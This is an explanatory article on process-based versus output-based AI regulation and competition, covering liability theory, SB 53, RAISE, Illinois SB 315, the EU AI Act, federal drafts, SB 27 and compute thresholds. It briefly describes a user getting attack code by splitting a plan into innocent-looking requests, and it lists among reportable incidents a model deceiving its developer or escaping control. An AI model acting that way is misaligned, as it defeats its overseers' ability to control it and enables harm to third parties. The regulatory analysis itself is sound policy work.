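# Regulating how AI is developed versus regulating what it produces, and the effect on competition

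## What is the difference between regulating how AI is built and regulating what it produces?

Much AI regulation falls into two kinds. A *process rule* governs how a company develops, tests, documents or reports on a model, and it applies whether or not the model ever harms anyone. One example is a law that requires a developer to publish its safety plans. An *output rule* attaches a duty or a liability to what a model produces or what someone uses it to do, such as a law against spreading fake sexual images of a real person. Legislators argue about the choice partly over safety and partly over competition, because each kind of rule may burden some companies more than others.

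### From training run to user

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a computer combines with a user's input to calculate a response. Developers set these numbers through training. In pretraining, they adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that pretraining once took about 99% of the computing used in training, but that by mid-2025 industry observers put post-training's share at 10 to 20% and expected it to grow. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a small, specialised dataset, that adapts an existing model to a task.

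Lawmakers measure a model's *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, in floating-point operations (FLOP). In AI law, FLOP is a count of operations rather than a speed. A *compute threshold* is a legal line set at a stated total, commonly 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. If one chip performs 10^15 operations a second, 10,000 chips running without a break need about 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

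Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains that "frontier" usually refers to models at the state of the art. Several laws define these models by a compute threshold. Building one costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms that do it.

Some of those firms keep their weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them. An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. "Open source" is a stricter standard. Ostrowski (2024), in *Regulating Machine Learning Open-Source Software*, reserves the term for software that comes with its source code, documentation and data, under a licence that lets others use it and build on it. A developer cannot recall weights once they are public. When Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in 2023, a week after Meta published the code, outside developers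 copied the model and built new applications from it.

Several parties may therefore be involved between the training of a model and a harm it causes. The developer trains the model, a downstream developer modifies it or builds a product on it, a deployer such as a bank or a hospital uses the product, and a user types the request. One company can fill all of these roles, and the boundaries between them can be unclear. *What Counts as an AI Startup*, from the investment firm a16z, quotes a speaker who asks whether the number of training operations for a model derived from someone else's includes the second developer's operations, the original developer's, or both.

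### The vocabulary

Some writers call process rules "throughput-based" and output rules "outcome-based". "Throughput" comes from political science, where scholars of the European Union used to judge its legitimacy by input (how far citizens take part) and output (how well its policies work). Later writers added throughput for what happens in between, as Starke and Lünich (2020) recount in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*. Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, describes it as the "black box" of governance. The word fits AI only loosely, because it originally refers to how a government works, not a company, and because training compute, the best-known measure in AI law, is strictly an input.

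AI policy writers more often contrast model-based with use-based regulation, as Ball and Ramakrishnan do, or development with deployment, as Ostrowski does. These pairs don't mean quite the same thing, because Ostrowski's "development" category includes laws that hold a developer liable for what other people later do with its model. Under the definitions above, such liability is an output rule, even though it applies to a developer. Two people can agree that a legislature should "regulate use, not development" and still disagree about whether a developer should pay for damage a user causes.

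### Trigger and duty

Separating a rule into its *trigger* and its *duty* clears up most of this confusion. The trigger is the fact that brings a model or a company under the rule, and the duty is what the rule then requires. The Institute for Law & AI, in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, points out that nobody can enforce or obey a rule about a category of product without a way to tell which products belong to it. The trigger serves that purpose, which is separate from reducing risk. The trigger and the duty can each concern either how AI is built or what it produces, which gives four combinations.

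| | Process duty: plan, test, document, report | Output duty: avoid harm or pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Process trigger: how the model was built** | California's SB 53 (2025). Developers of models above a compute threshold publish safety frameworks and report incidents. | California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024). Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP would have owed reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", with damages for a breach that caused them. |
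| **Output trigger: what the model makes or does** | Texas's HB 1709 (a bill, under consideration until March 2025). Companies using AI in decisions about jobs, loans or insurance would have written risk plans and impact assessments. | New York's S. 1042A (2023). A person who spreads sexual images of someone without consent is liable. |

Real bills can fit more than one cell of the table. SB 1047 also required safety plans, so it belongs partly in the top left. Triggers can also be based on the company instead of the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour an *entity-based rule*, which would cover, for example, any firm that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

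The bottom-left cell causes the most trouble in public argument. HB 1709 required much the same kind of paperwork that critics dislike in process rules, and it applied to far more companies, even though people call it "use-based", which suggests light regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of an employer who advertises a job on social media. Because the platform's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement, and so affects access to employment, the employer would plausibly have needed an impact assessment to post it. This reading is a stretch, and they note that a judge might find it absurd, but the bill's text did not rule it out.

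A rule's effect on competition depends on both its trigger, which determines who bears the burden, and its duty, which determines how heavy that burden is. A startup may never face an expensive duty if the trigger is high, but a modest duty with a broad trigger can reach thousands of small firms.

### Standards set in advance

The choice between regulating methods and regulating results is much older than AI. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator intervenes.

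- *Technology-based* rules, also known as design standards, step in at the acting stage and name the equipment or method. An AI version would be a law saying that developers must fine-tune models with feedback from human raters.
- *Performance-based* rules step in at the output stage. They set a result, such as a maximum exposure to a chemical, and leave the method to the firm.
- *Management-based* rules step in at the planning stage. The firm must study its own hazards and write its own plan for controlling them.

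American food safety law shows how management-based regulation works. Under the Department of Agriculture's 1996 rules, a meat processor must chart every stage of production, list the hazards at each, find the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point and keep records. Inspectors do not approve the plan beforehand, but they can read the records, take samples, and find a violation if the plan is inadequate or contaminated meat leaves the plant. Massachusetts has a weaker rule for toxic chemicals, under which firms must write a plan to use less of them but need not follow it.

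Coglianese and Lazer argue that performance standards suit industries where the regulator can measure results cheaply, while design standards suit industries where firms are similar and their technology is stable. Where neither condition holds, they see the strongest case for management-based rules, because firms know more than the regulator about how their own operations cause harm.

Frontier AI looks like that hard case. No one has settled how to measure a model's dangerous tendencies, and development methods keep changing. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, gained much of its ability from new post-training and from longer "thinking" at the time of use, which a design standard written a year earlier would have missed. This helps explain why SB 53 requires developers to write and publish their own frameworks. Coglianese and Lazer also treat pure disclosure as an elementary form of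 management-based regulation when its purpose is to change how managers behave. Heavier process duties have at least been proposed. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, examines registration, auditing and licensing alongside disclosure. Licensing is a much heavier burden than publishing a document, because a company needs the licence before it may operate at all.

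Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms allowed to write their own plans will probably not carry out costly ones in ways that serve the public unless the regulator can make them. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles for frontier developers, adding close oversight, and moving towards specific rules as knowledge improves. One of its stated assumptions is that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. That seems fair for a company with a large legal department, but much less obviously so for a company of twelve people, which might prefer a rigid checklist.

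### Payment after harm

Liability makes a firm pay if it causes harm, whereas all three kinds of standard tell it what to do or what result to reach. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm. Society does best when the total, *x + p(x)h*, is as small as possible. Under strict liability the firm pays for every harm it causes, so it faces the same total and chooses the right amount of care without a regulator. Under negligence it pays only if its care fell below what a court thinks due. Shavell (2008) shows in *Liability for Accidents* that negligence also leads to the right care if the court sets the standard correctly, though it does not limit how much of a risky activity the firm undertakes.

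Shavell (1983) identifies four conditions that determine the choice between liability for harm and safety regulation.

1. **Knowledge.** If firms understand the risks better than the state does, liability has the advantage, because it leaves the decision with them.
2. **Ability to pay.** If the harm could exceed a firm's assets, the firm ignores the excess, and regulation has the advantage.
3. **The chance of escaping suit.** If victims cannot trace a harm to its cause, liability again deters too little.
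4. **Administrative cost.** Regulation costs money all the time, liability only when harm occurs. Each case is expensive, though: estimates that Shavell cites put the cost at a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

The second condition, which economists call the judgment-proof problem, matters most for competition. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents $5 million in expected harm, so it is worth buying, and a firm with several billion dollars would buy it. A startup worth $10 million can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves it only $50,000 in expected losses, and it has no financial reason to spend the $2 million.

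Frontier AI developers know far more about their models than any agency does, which favours liability. But the worst harms would exceed most firms' assets, and tracing an attack to a particular model may be hard, which favours regulation. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that either can work better than the other, and that using both is generally better than using one alone.

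### One cyberattack under both regimes

Suppose a large company trains a model above the compute threshold and sells access to it. A user breaks a plan into innocent-looking requests, gets working attack code, and uses it to shut down a firm that processes payments for hospitals, causing $2 billion in damage.

Under a process regime like SB 53, most of the developer's duties come before the attack. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists them. The developer must publish a safety framework and, before it offers a new model to others, a report on that model. It must also send its assessments of catastrophic risk to the California Office of Emergency Services. After the attack, it must report the event to the state if it fits the statutory definition of a critical safety incident. The legislature had such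 cases in mind, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) quotes its concern about "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking". Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) notes that the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty if the developer neglects these duties.

The developer owes these duties to the public and the state. The payment firm gets nothing from them. The developer can be penalized only for failing to file the required documents correctly, whether or not an attack happens.

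Under an output regime, no one files anything beforehand. After the attack, the user faces prosecution and owes the payment firm damages. Perault (2025) argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that the law ordinarily treats tools this way, punishing a person who misuses a hammer rather than regulating how hammers are made. But the attacker may be abroad or unidentified, and almost certainly does not have $2 billion, so the payment firm's lawyers will look for someone who does and sue the developer.

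A negligence court would then ask what the developer had done to foresee and prevent misuse, such as testing the model for hacking ability or watching for suspicious accounts. The development process would become evidence, judged in hindsight, with damages at stake and no list of steps that would have been enough. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a safe harbour as a remedy. It would shield participating developers from tort claims over users' misuse while leaving them liable under existing statutes and for harm from their own use of their models. SB 1047, by contrast, would have let the Attorney General seek damages from a developer whose lack of reasonable care led to a harm on this scale.

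If the attacker had instead used an open-weight model that a four-person company had fine-tuned, weakening its safeguards, those four people would probably have no obligations under the process regime because their own training compute is tiny. The original developer would owe the same documents as before, but it could not cut off the attacker's copy. Under the output regime, a court could hold the four people liable for $2 billion they will never have, and the payment firm might also sue the original developer over a use that the developer could not see.

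### The competition claim and its rival

The most common argument against process rules is that they favour large companies. Perault makes it for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in startups and so has a stake in the answer. He writes that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance, while a startup cannot. The argument rests on *fixed compliance costs*, which do not grow with a firm's size or sales and so take a larger share of a small firm's budget. Ostrowski extends the argument to open-source developers, with the example of a nonprofit that must pass audits or obtain a licence before it can give away an image generator. Guha and colleagues, academics at Stanford, share part of the concern. They write that some proposals could strengthen powerful incumbents even while serving legitimate public aims.

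A legislature can set a rule's trigger high enough to leave small firms out. Caputo (2025) describes this as an attraction of compute-based rules, which concentrate the burden on the big companies best able to bear it, but he doubts this advantage will last as pretraining becomes less important. The competition claim holds against a rule with a high trigger only if the rule still covers small firms in practice or raises their costs indirectly, for example by discouraging a large developer from releasing weights they depend on. Even a16z does not reject every process rule. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, it asks for a national standard on model transparency as well as punishment for harmful uses.

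The rival claim is that output rules can burden small and open developers more heavily. These rules often have no size threshold, and a lawsuit that a large company can absorb may put a small one out of business. Open-weight developers also cannot monitor or withdraw what they have released. Courts may add to the disadvantage. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), on AI that gives legal help, cites research showing that judges rely on industry custom when they decide what counts as careful, which penalises firms that work in unusual ways. In frontier AI, the established laboratories would largely set that custom.

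The judgment-proof problem weakens this rival claim, since a startup that can lose only $10 million leaves its victims to bear any harm beyond that amount. Lawmakers could address this by requiring developers to carry insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that premiums would turn a remote loss into a regular bill, and that insurance would have to be mandatory because a firm with little to lose has no reason to insure against claims it could never pay. The requirement would give developers more reason to take care, but it would also add a recurring cost for small developers, and insurers would have very few frontier AI disasters on which to base their premiums.

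## What do rules on development now require, and of whom?

The threshold of 10^26 operations entered American policy in October 2023 through President Biden's Executive Order 14110. Companies that trained a model with more operations than that had to tell the federal government about the training, how they protected the model's weights and how it did in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach 10^26 in under twelve days. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalized it, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. State legislatures then took up the subject and kept the 10^26 threshold.

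### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, classifies developers by training compute and revenue. Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a technology group cannot avoid that category by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales.

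Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed model. A company with annual revenue below $500 million need only give a web address, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A model card, the technical summary that developers commonly publish with a model, is enough if it contains those items. Every frontier developer must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it may not silence or punish employees who work on such risks and report a serious danger.

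The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers. They must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten topics, including how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from using a model inside the company. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Their transparency reports must also summarise their risk assessments and the results. They must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must also give safety staff an anonymous channel for complaints and update whoever complained every month.

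Under SB 53, large frontier developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A smaller frontier developer that skips its transparency report also breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53, though its employees can still sue over retaliation.

According to the bill's findings, this tilt is deliberate, as the legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", though it added that their models might need further legislation later. It also called for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would widen access to computing power, but that part takes effect only if a later budget funds it.

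SB 53 also partly settles how to count training when a model is built on someone else's. A model's total computing includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning, so on that clause alone every adapted copy of a frontier model would also be a frontier model. But a person counts as a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, the required amount of computing themselves. A startup that adapts another company's frontier model with a little extra training therefore seems to fall outside the law altogether.

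The incident duty is narrower than its name suggests. It covers four events:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

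"Catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The $2 billion attack on hospital payments described earlier would probably not qualify, because the model acted under the oversight of the person who planned and ran it, so the developer would not have to report it. A company would also not have to report that thieves had copied its most powerful model if nobody was hurt.

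SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to each topic in a framework and then holds it to that description, but the law sets no minimum level of safety. A company that promises little therefore takes on little legal risk. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, presents the arrangement as a way to gather evidence, in which companies design and disclose their own practices and government checks their claims. According to the report, California still has to work out, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be and which companies the law should cover. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and must consider whether a developer can tell before training begins that the law will apply to it.

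### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was much stricter when it passed the legislature in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments with legislators. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's definitions and two tiers, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Unlike California's law, it also sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, lets the state write further rules, and does not protect whistleblowers. Large developers must also keep a current filing with the state on who owns them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's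 *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains.

Illinois followed in early July 2026 with SB 315. The three statutes share one regulatory template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois copied the 72-hour reporting deadline, shortened to 24 hours where life is in immediate danger. Reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Each year a large frontier developer must also hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with the act, and must publish a redacted version of the result. No other state requires an outside audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits start a year later,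 according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Fines run to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that.

A developer that sells across the country has to satisfy California, New York and Illinois. From January it will in practice work to the 72-hour deadline everywhere, since it would gain little by notifying California twelve days after New York. The Illinois audit will also have effects outside the state, because the auditor will examine the same safety framework that the company publishes for everyone.

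Legislators elsewhere have dropped the audit requirement. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, California's legislators added outside assessment to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and New York dropped it after fierce opposition. Newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York omit the "kill switch" in SB 1047, a duty to be able to shut a model down completely. SB 1047 would also have put duties on companies that rent out computing power, whereas SB 53 and RAISE regulate only model developers. The paper concludes that the most demanding proposals failed, while milder ones that match what the industry already does became law.

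A law modelled on the leading companies' existing practice affects competition because it adds little to their costs, while a newcomer would have to set up the same processes from scratch. In these three states, though, a newcomer does not need most of those processes until its revenue passes $500 million.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to much smaller models. It covers any *general-purpose AI model*. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A hundred chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would exceed that threshold in less than twelve days.

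The provider of such a model must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training material. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

The Act presumes that a model above 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which brings further duties. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU. It must also report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. A company can argue that its model is less capable than the figure implies, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. CSIS finds that the EU covers more models, more risks and more kinds of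 harm than any American state, including large-scale manipulation of the public and violations of rights.

Neither European threshold includes a revenue test. A company with no sales has the same basic duties as Google for a model trained at the same scale, although the Act's preamble calls for simpler ways for small firms to comply. The guidelines protect most companies that adapt other people's models from these duties. A company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original, and then it is responsible only for its modification.

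The Act states these duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Signing the Code is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but a company that doesn't sign must persuade the Commission by other means. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which concerns only models with systemic risk. Under the Code, a provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day deadline therefore covers some thefts of weights that need not be reported in California.

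The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own tests, order a model off the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. A startup is unlikely to face the maximum, because the Commission has to keep fines proportionate, but California does not fine smaller developers at all. The amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, known as the Digital Omnibus, were mainly about delaying the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI and left the core duties on general-purpose models in place.

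### Washington's orders and drafts

No American federal statute yet governs how companies develop frontier models. In its first year, the second Trump administration mostly opposed state rules. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. CSIS dates the shift in the administration's attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then briefly considered making companies submit their most capable models for review before release.

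The order that President Trump signed in June 2026 directs agencies to build a classified set of tests for hacking ability, which will decide which models count as "covered". There is no compute threshold. Developers of covered models may give the government up to 30 days of early access before they share the model with other trusted partners. The order disclaims any licensing requirement and sets no penalty for companies that decline. Companies may still feel pressure to agree, since the government is a large customer and has other powers it can use. On June 12, CSIS notes, the government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models.

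On June 4, two days after the signing, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act.

It adopts most of the states' template, including the threshold of 10^26 operations, the $500 million threshold for large developers, and the requirements for published frameworks, transparency reports, and incident reports within 15 days or 24 hours. These reports would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models.

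The Future of Privacy Forum identifies several differences between the draft and the state laws. Only a company with more than $50 million in revenue would count as a frontier developer under the draft. California requires a transparency report from a well-funded laboratory that has trained a frontier model but sells nothing, while the draft would require nothing from it. An incident could be reportable under the draft without causing actual harm, but the draft omits cases where a model deceives its developer. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a failure that lasted a year could cost $365 million.

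The audits would also go deeper than those in Illinois. Large developers would have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization" within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The auditor would check compliance and also judge whether the company's precautions are adequate to the risk. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) adds that auditors could refer violations to federal and state attorneys general, and would have to do so if a catastrophe looked imminent. These audits would come closest to giving an outsider a say over the substance of a company's safety plan. NetChoice, a technology industry group that supports the overall effort, objected to the "aggressive auditing regime", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

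On July 23 Obernolte introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Trahan is a cosponsor. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that vary with the size of the developer, from model cards to risk frameworks and independent audits, under uniform national standards meant to avoid differing state rules. As of mid-September, none of the AI bills approved by House committees had reached the floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Any bill still pending when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) confirms that the larger draft had still not been formally introduced in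 December.

### A cap on research: California's SB 27

Every binding rule so far lets a company develop AI as fast as it likes, provided that it tests, documents and reports. SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which California State Senator Josh Becker unveiled on December 7, 2026, would limit how much of its computing power a leading company may devote to making AI more capable. In *RTFB*, which reviews the new California bills and endorses SB 27, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the bill can seriously slow progress. He notes that it arrived alongside AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53, and SB 11, which would impose an outright moratorium.

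Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain the mechanics. They support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they also list its weaknesses at length. It applies to a "very large frontier developer", meaning a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past twelve months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. This is close to the entity-based trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, with a compute threshold added. Two limits would start on April 1, 2027:

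- **A compute cap.** Only a set percentage of the company's computing power could go to frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents that do research.
- **A deployment lag.** For a set period after a model's weights last changed, the company could sell the model, test it, train it further or use it for safety and security work, but could not use it to automate its own frontier research.

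The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the lag blank. From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could impose further limits or require that a minimum share of computing go to safety. Fines per violation per day would be up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The bill leaves that percentage blank too.

SB 27 would affect competition differently from a disclosure law. It would apply only to the leading companies, and during the lag a startup could use a leader's newest model for AI research that the leader could not. Lifland and colleagues see this as a loophole, because the startup's results might reach the leader. They also worry that companies could do their research with models trained with just under 10^25 operations, which the limits do not cover.

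A percentage cap would also affect the leaders unequally. Suppose research were limited to 50% of a company's computing. A company with 1,000 units that uses 400 to serve customers and 600 for research would have to cut research by a sixth, to 500. A rival with 200 units that uses 20 for customers and 180 for research would have to cut research by almost half, to 100. The company with the bigger established business would lose a smaller share of its research, and it could win back research capacity by signing up more customers. The cap would most restrict a challenger that has spent $1 billion but has few customers.

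### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Deadline and maximum penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for biological data; clusters above 10^20 operations a second | Report training, security and test results | No incident deadline or fine in the order | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; upper tier above $500 million revenue | All: transparency report, incident reports. Large: safety framework, risk summaries | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent; $1 million per violation, large developers only | In force |
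| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | Similar to California, plus ownership filings for large developers; no whistleblower protection | 72 hours; $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Similar to California, plus ownership filings and a yearly outside audit for large developers | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent; $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
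| EU AI Act | About 10^23 FLOP; 10^25 for systemic risk | All: documentation, copyright policy, training summary. Systemic risk: testing, risk reduction, security | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice; 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| June 2026 executive order | Hacking ability in classified tests | Voluntary early access for the government | Up to 30 days' access; no penalty | In effect |
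| Great American AI Act | 10^26 FLOP and $50 million revenue; upper tier above $500 million | Similar to California, plus audits every six months for large developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent; $1 million per violation per day | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Tiers by size of developer | Model cards, risk frameworks, audits | "Timely" incident reports | Introduced July 2026; not enacted |
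| California SB 27 | $1 billion in yearly research spending and a model above 10^25 FLOP | Cap on research computing; lag before internal research use; public reports | Limits start April 2027; $1 million or a share of revenue per violation per day | Introduced December 2026 |

### Where development ends and use begins

The Great American AI Act draft would also bar states for three years from adopting or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of" an AI model. The draft defines development as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment", according to DLA Piper. States would keep their generally applicable laws and their laws on how companies distribute, offer or use AI after deployment. This *pre-emption*, the overriding of state law by federal law, is far narrower than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate struck from a budget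 bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

The draft's line depends on timing, so it does not match the division between process and output rules. Incident reporting is a process duty, yet most incidents that matter to the public will happen after a model's release. Under the draft's wording, a state could argue that it may still require such reports, though the sponsors seem to intend otherwise. A document from Trahan's office, quoted by Roll Call, lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as "federalized", without explaining how that differs from pre-emption.

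The same document names two other California laws. AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, is clearly a rule on development. SB 942 is harder to classify. Part of it concerns watermarks, the hidden marks that identify an image or a recording as AI-generated. A watermark is a feature of what a model produces, but a developer generally has to build it in before release, and the document treats that part of the law as pre-empted. The Future of Privacy Forum raises the same problem for laws on chatbots. A state could probably still regulate how a company offers a chatbot to the public, but if the company can only comply by training or designing the model differently, it can argue that the law regulates development.

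Ordinary negligence law, by contrast, would survive because it applies to everyone. A state's courts could therefore still influence how companies develop AI, but a statute requiring particular tests in advance would not survive. SB 27's compute cap would not survive either, if it became law. The outcome for the bill's deployment lag is less certain. The lag restricts what a company does with a finished model, which may already be on sale, but the company would be using that model to develop the next one.

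Obernolte and Trahan argue that the rule should be national because companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all fifty. Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, replies in Roll Call that the draft turns the current minimum under state law into a maximum. He understates the draft's audit requirements, which are stricter than anything now in force in the states. His objection is stronger on timing, because states could not respond to a new danger from development for three years, and the federal disclosure and audit duties would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

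Small developers would gain less from the draft than the usual case for pre-emption implies. The state frontier laws it would displace already limit their expensive duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Removing AB 2013, which has no size threshold, would save startups money. But all fifty states could still write rules on use, which often apply to companies of any size.

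## How well does a compute threshold pick out the most capable models?

Seven of the nine rules just compared use training compute in their triggers. Such a trigger works only if the models above the threshold are the ones lawmakers worry about. By the end of 2026, some of the most capable models were below it.

### Why lawmakers count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for using training compute as the measure. A developer can calculate the total before training starts from the size of the model and the amount of data. A regulator can therefore impose duties early, such as protecting the weights from theft during training, whereas a model's capabilities can't be tested until it exists. Large runs are also hard to hide, because the cloud provider that owns the chips can see how much they are being used without looking at the data or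 the model's design.

Because more computing costs more money, a compute threshold also roughly sorts developers by wealth. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming an optimistic 2024 rental rate and excluding staff and experiments.

The link between compute and ability is less direct. During pretraining, developers measure *loss*, which is how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. *Scaling laws* are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate loss to compute. In the 2020 version by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute, so ten times the compute lowers loss by about 11%. Models with lower loss usually perform better at coding, mathematics and other tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if misused.

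Each of these steps holds only loosely. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly, and performance on a few tasks gets worse before it gets better. The danger also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well everyone else can defend themselves. Heim and Koessler, who support compute thresholds, call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

### Working out a model's total

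For a language model of the usual design, a good estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters that the computer uses on each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 comes from counting the arithmetic. To process one token, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, so four more.

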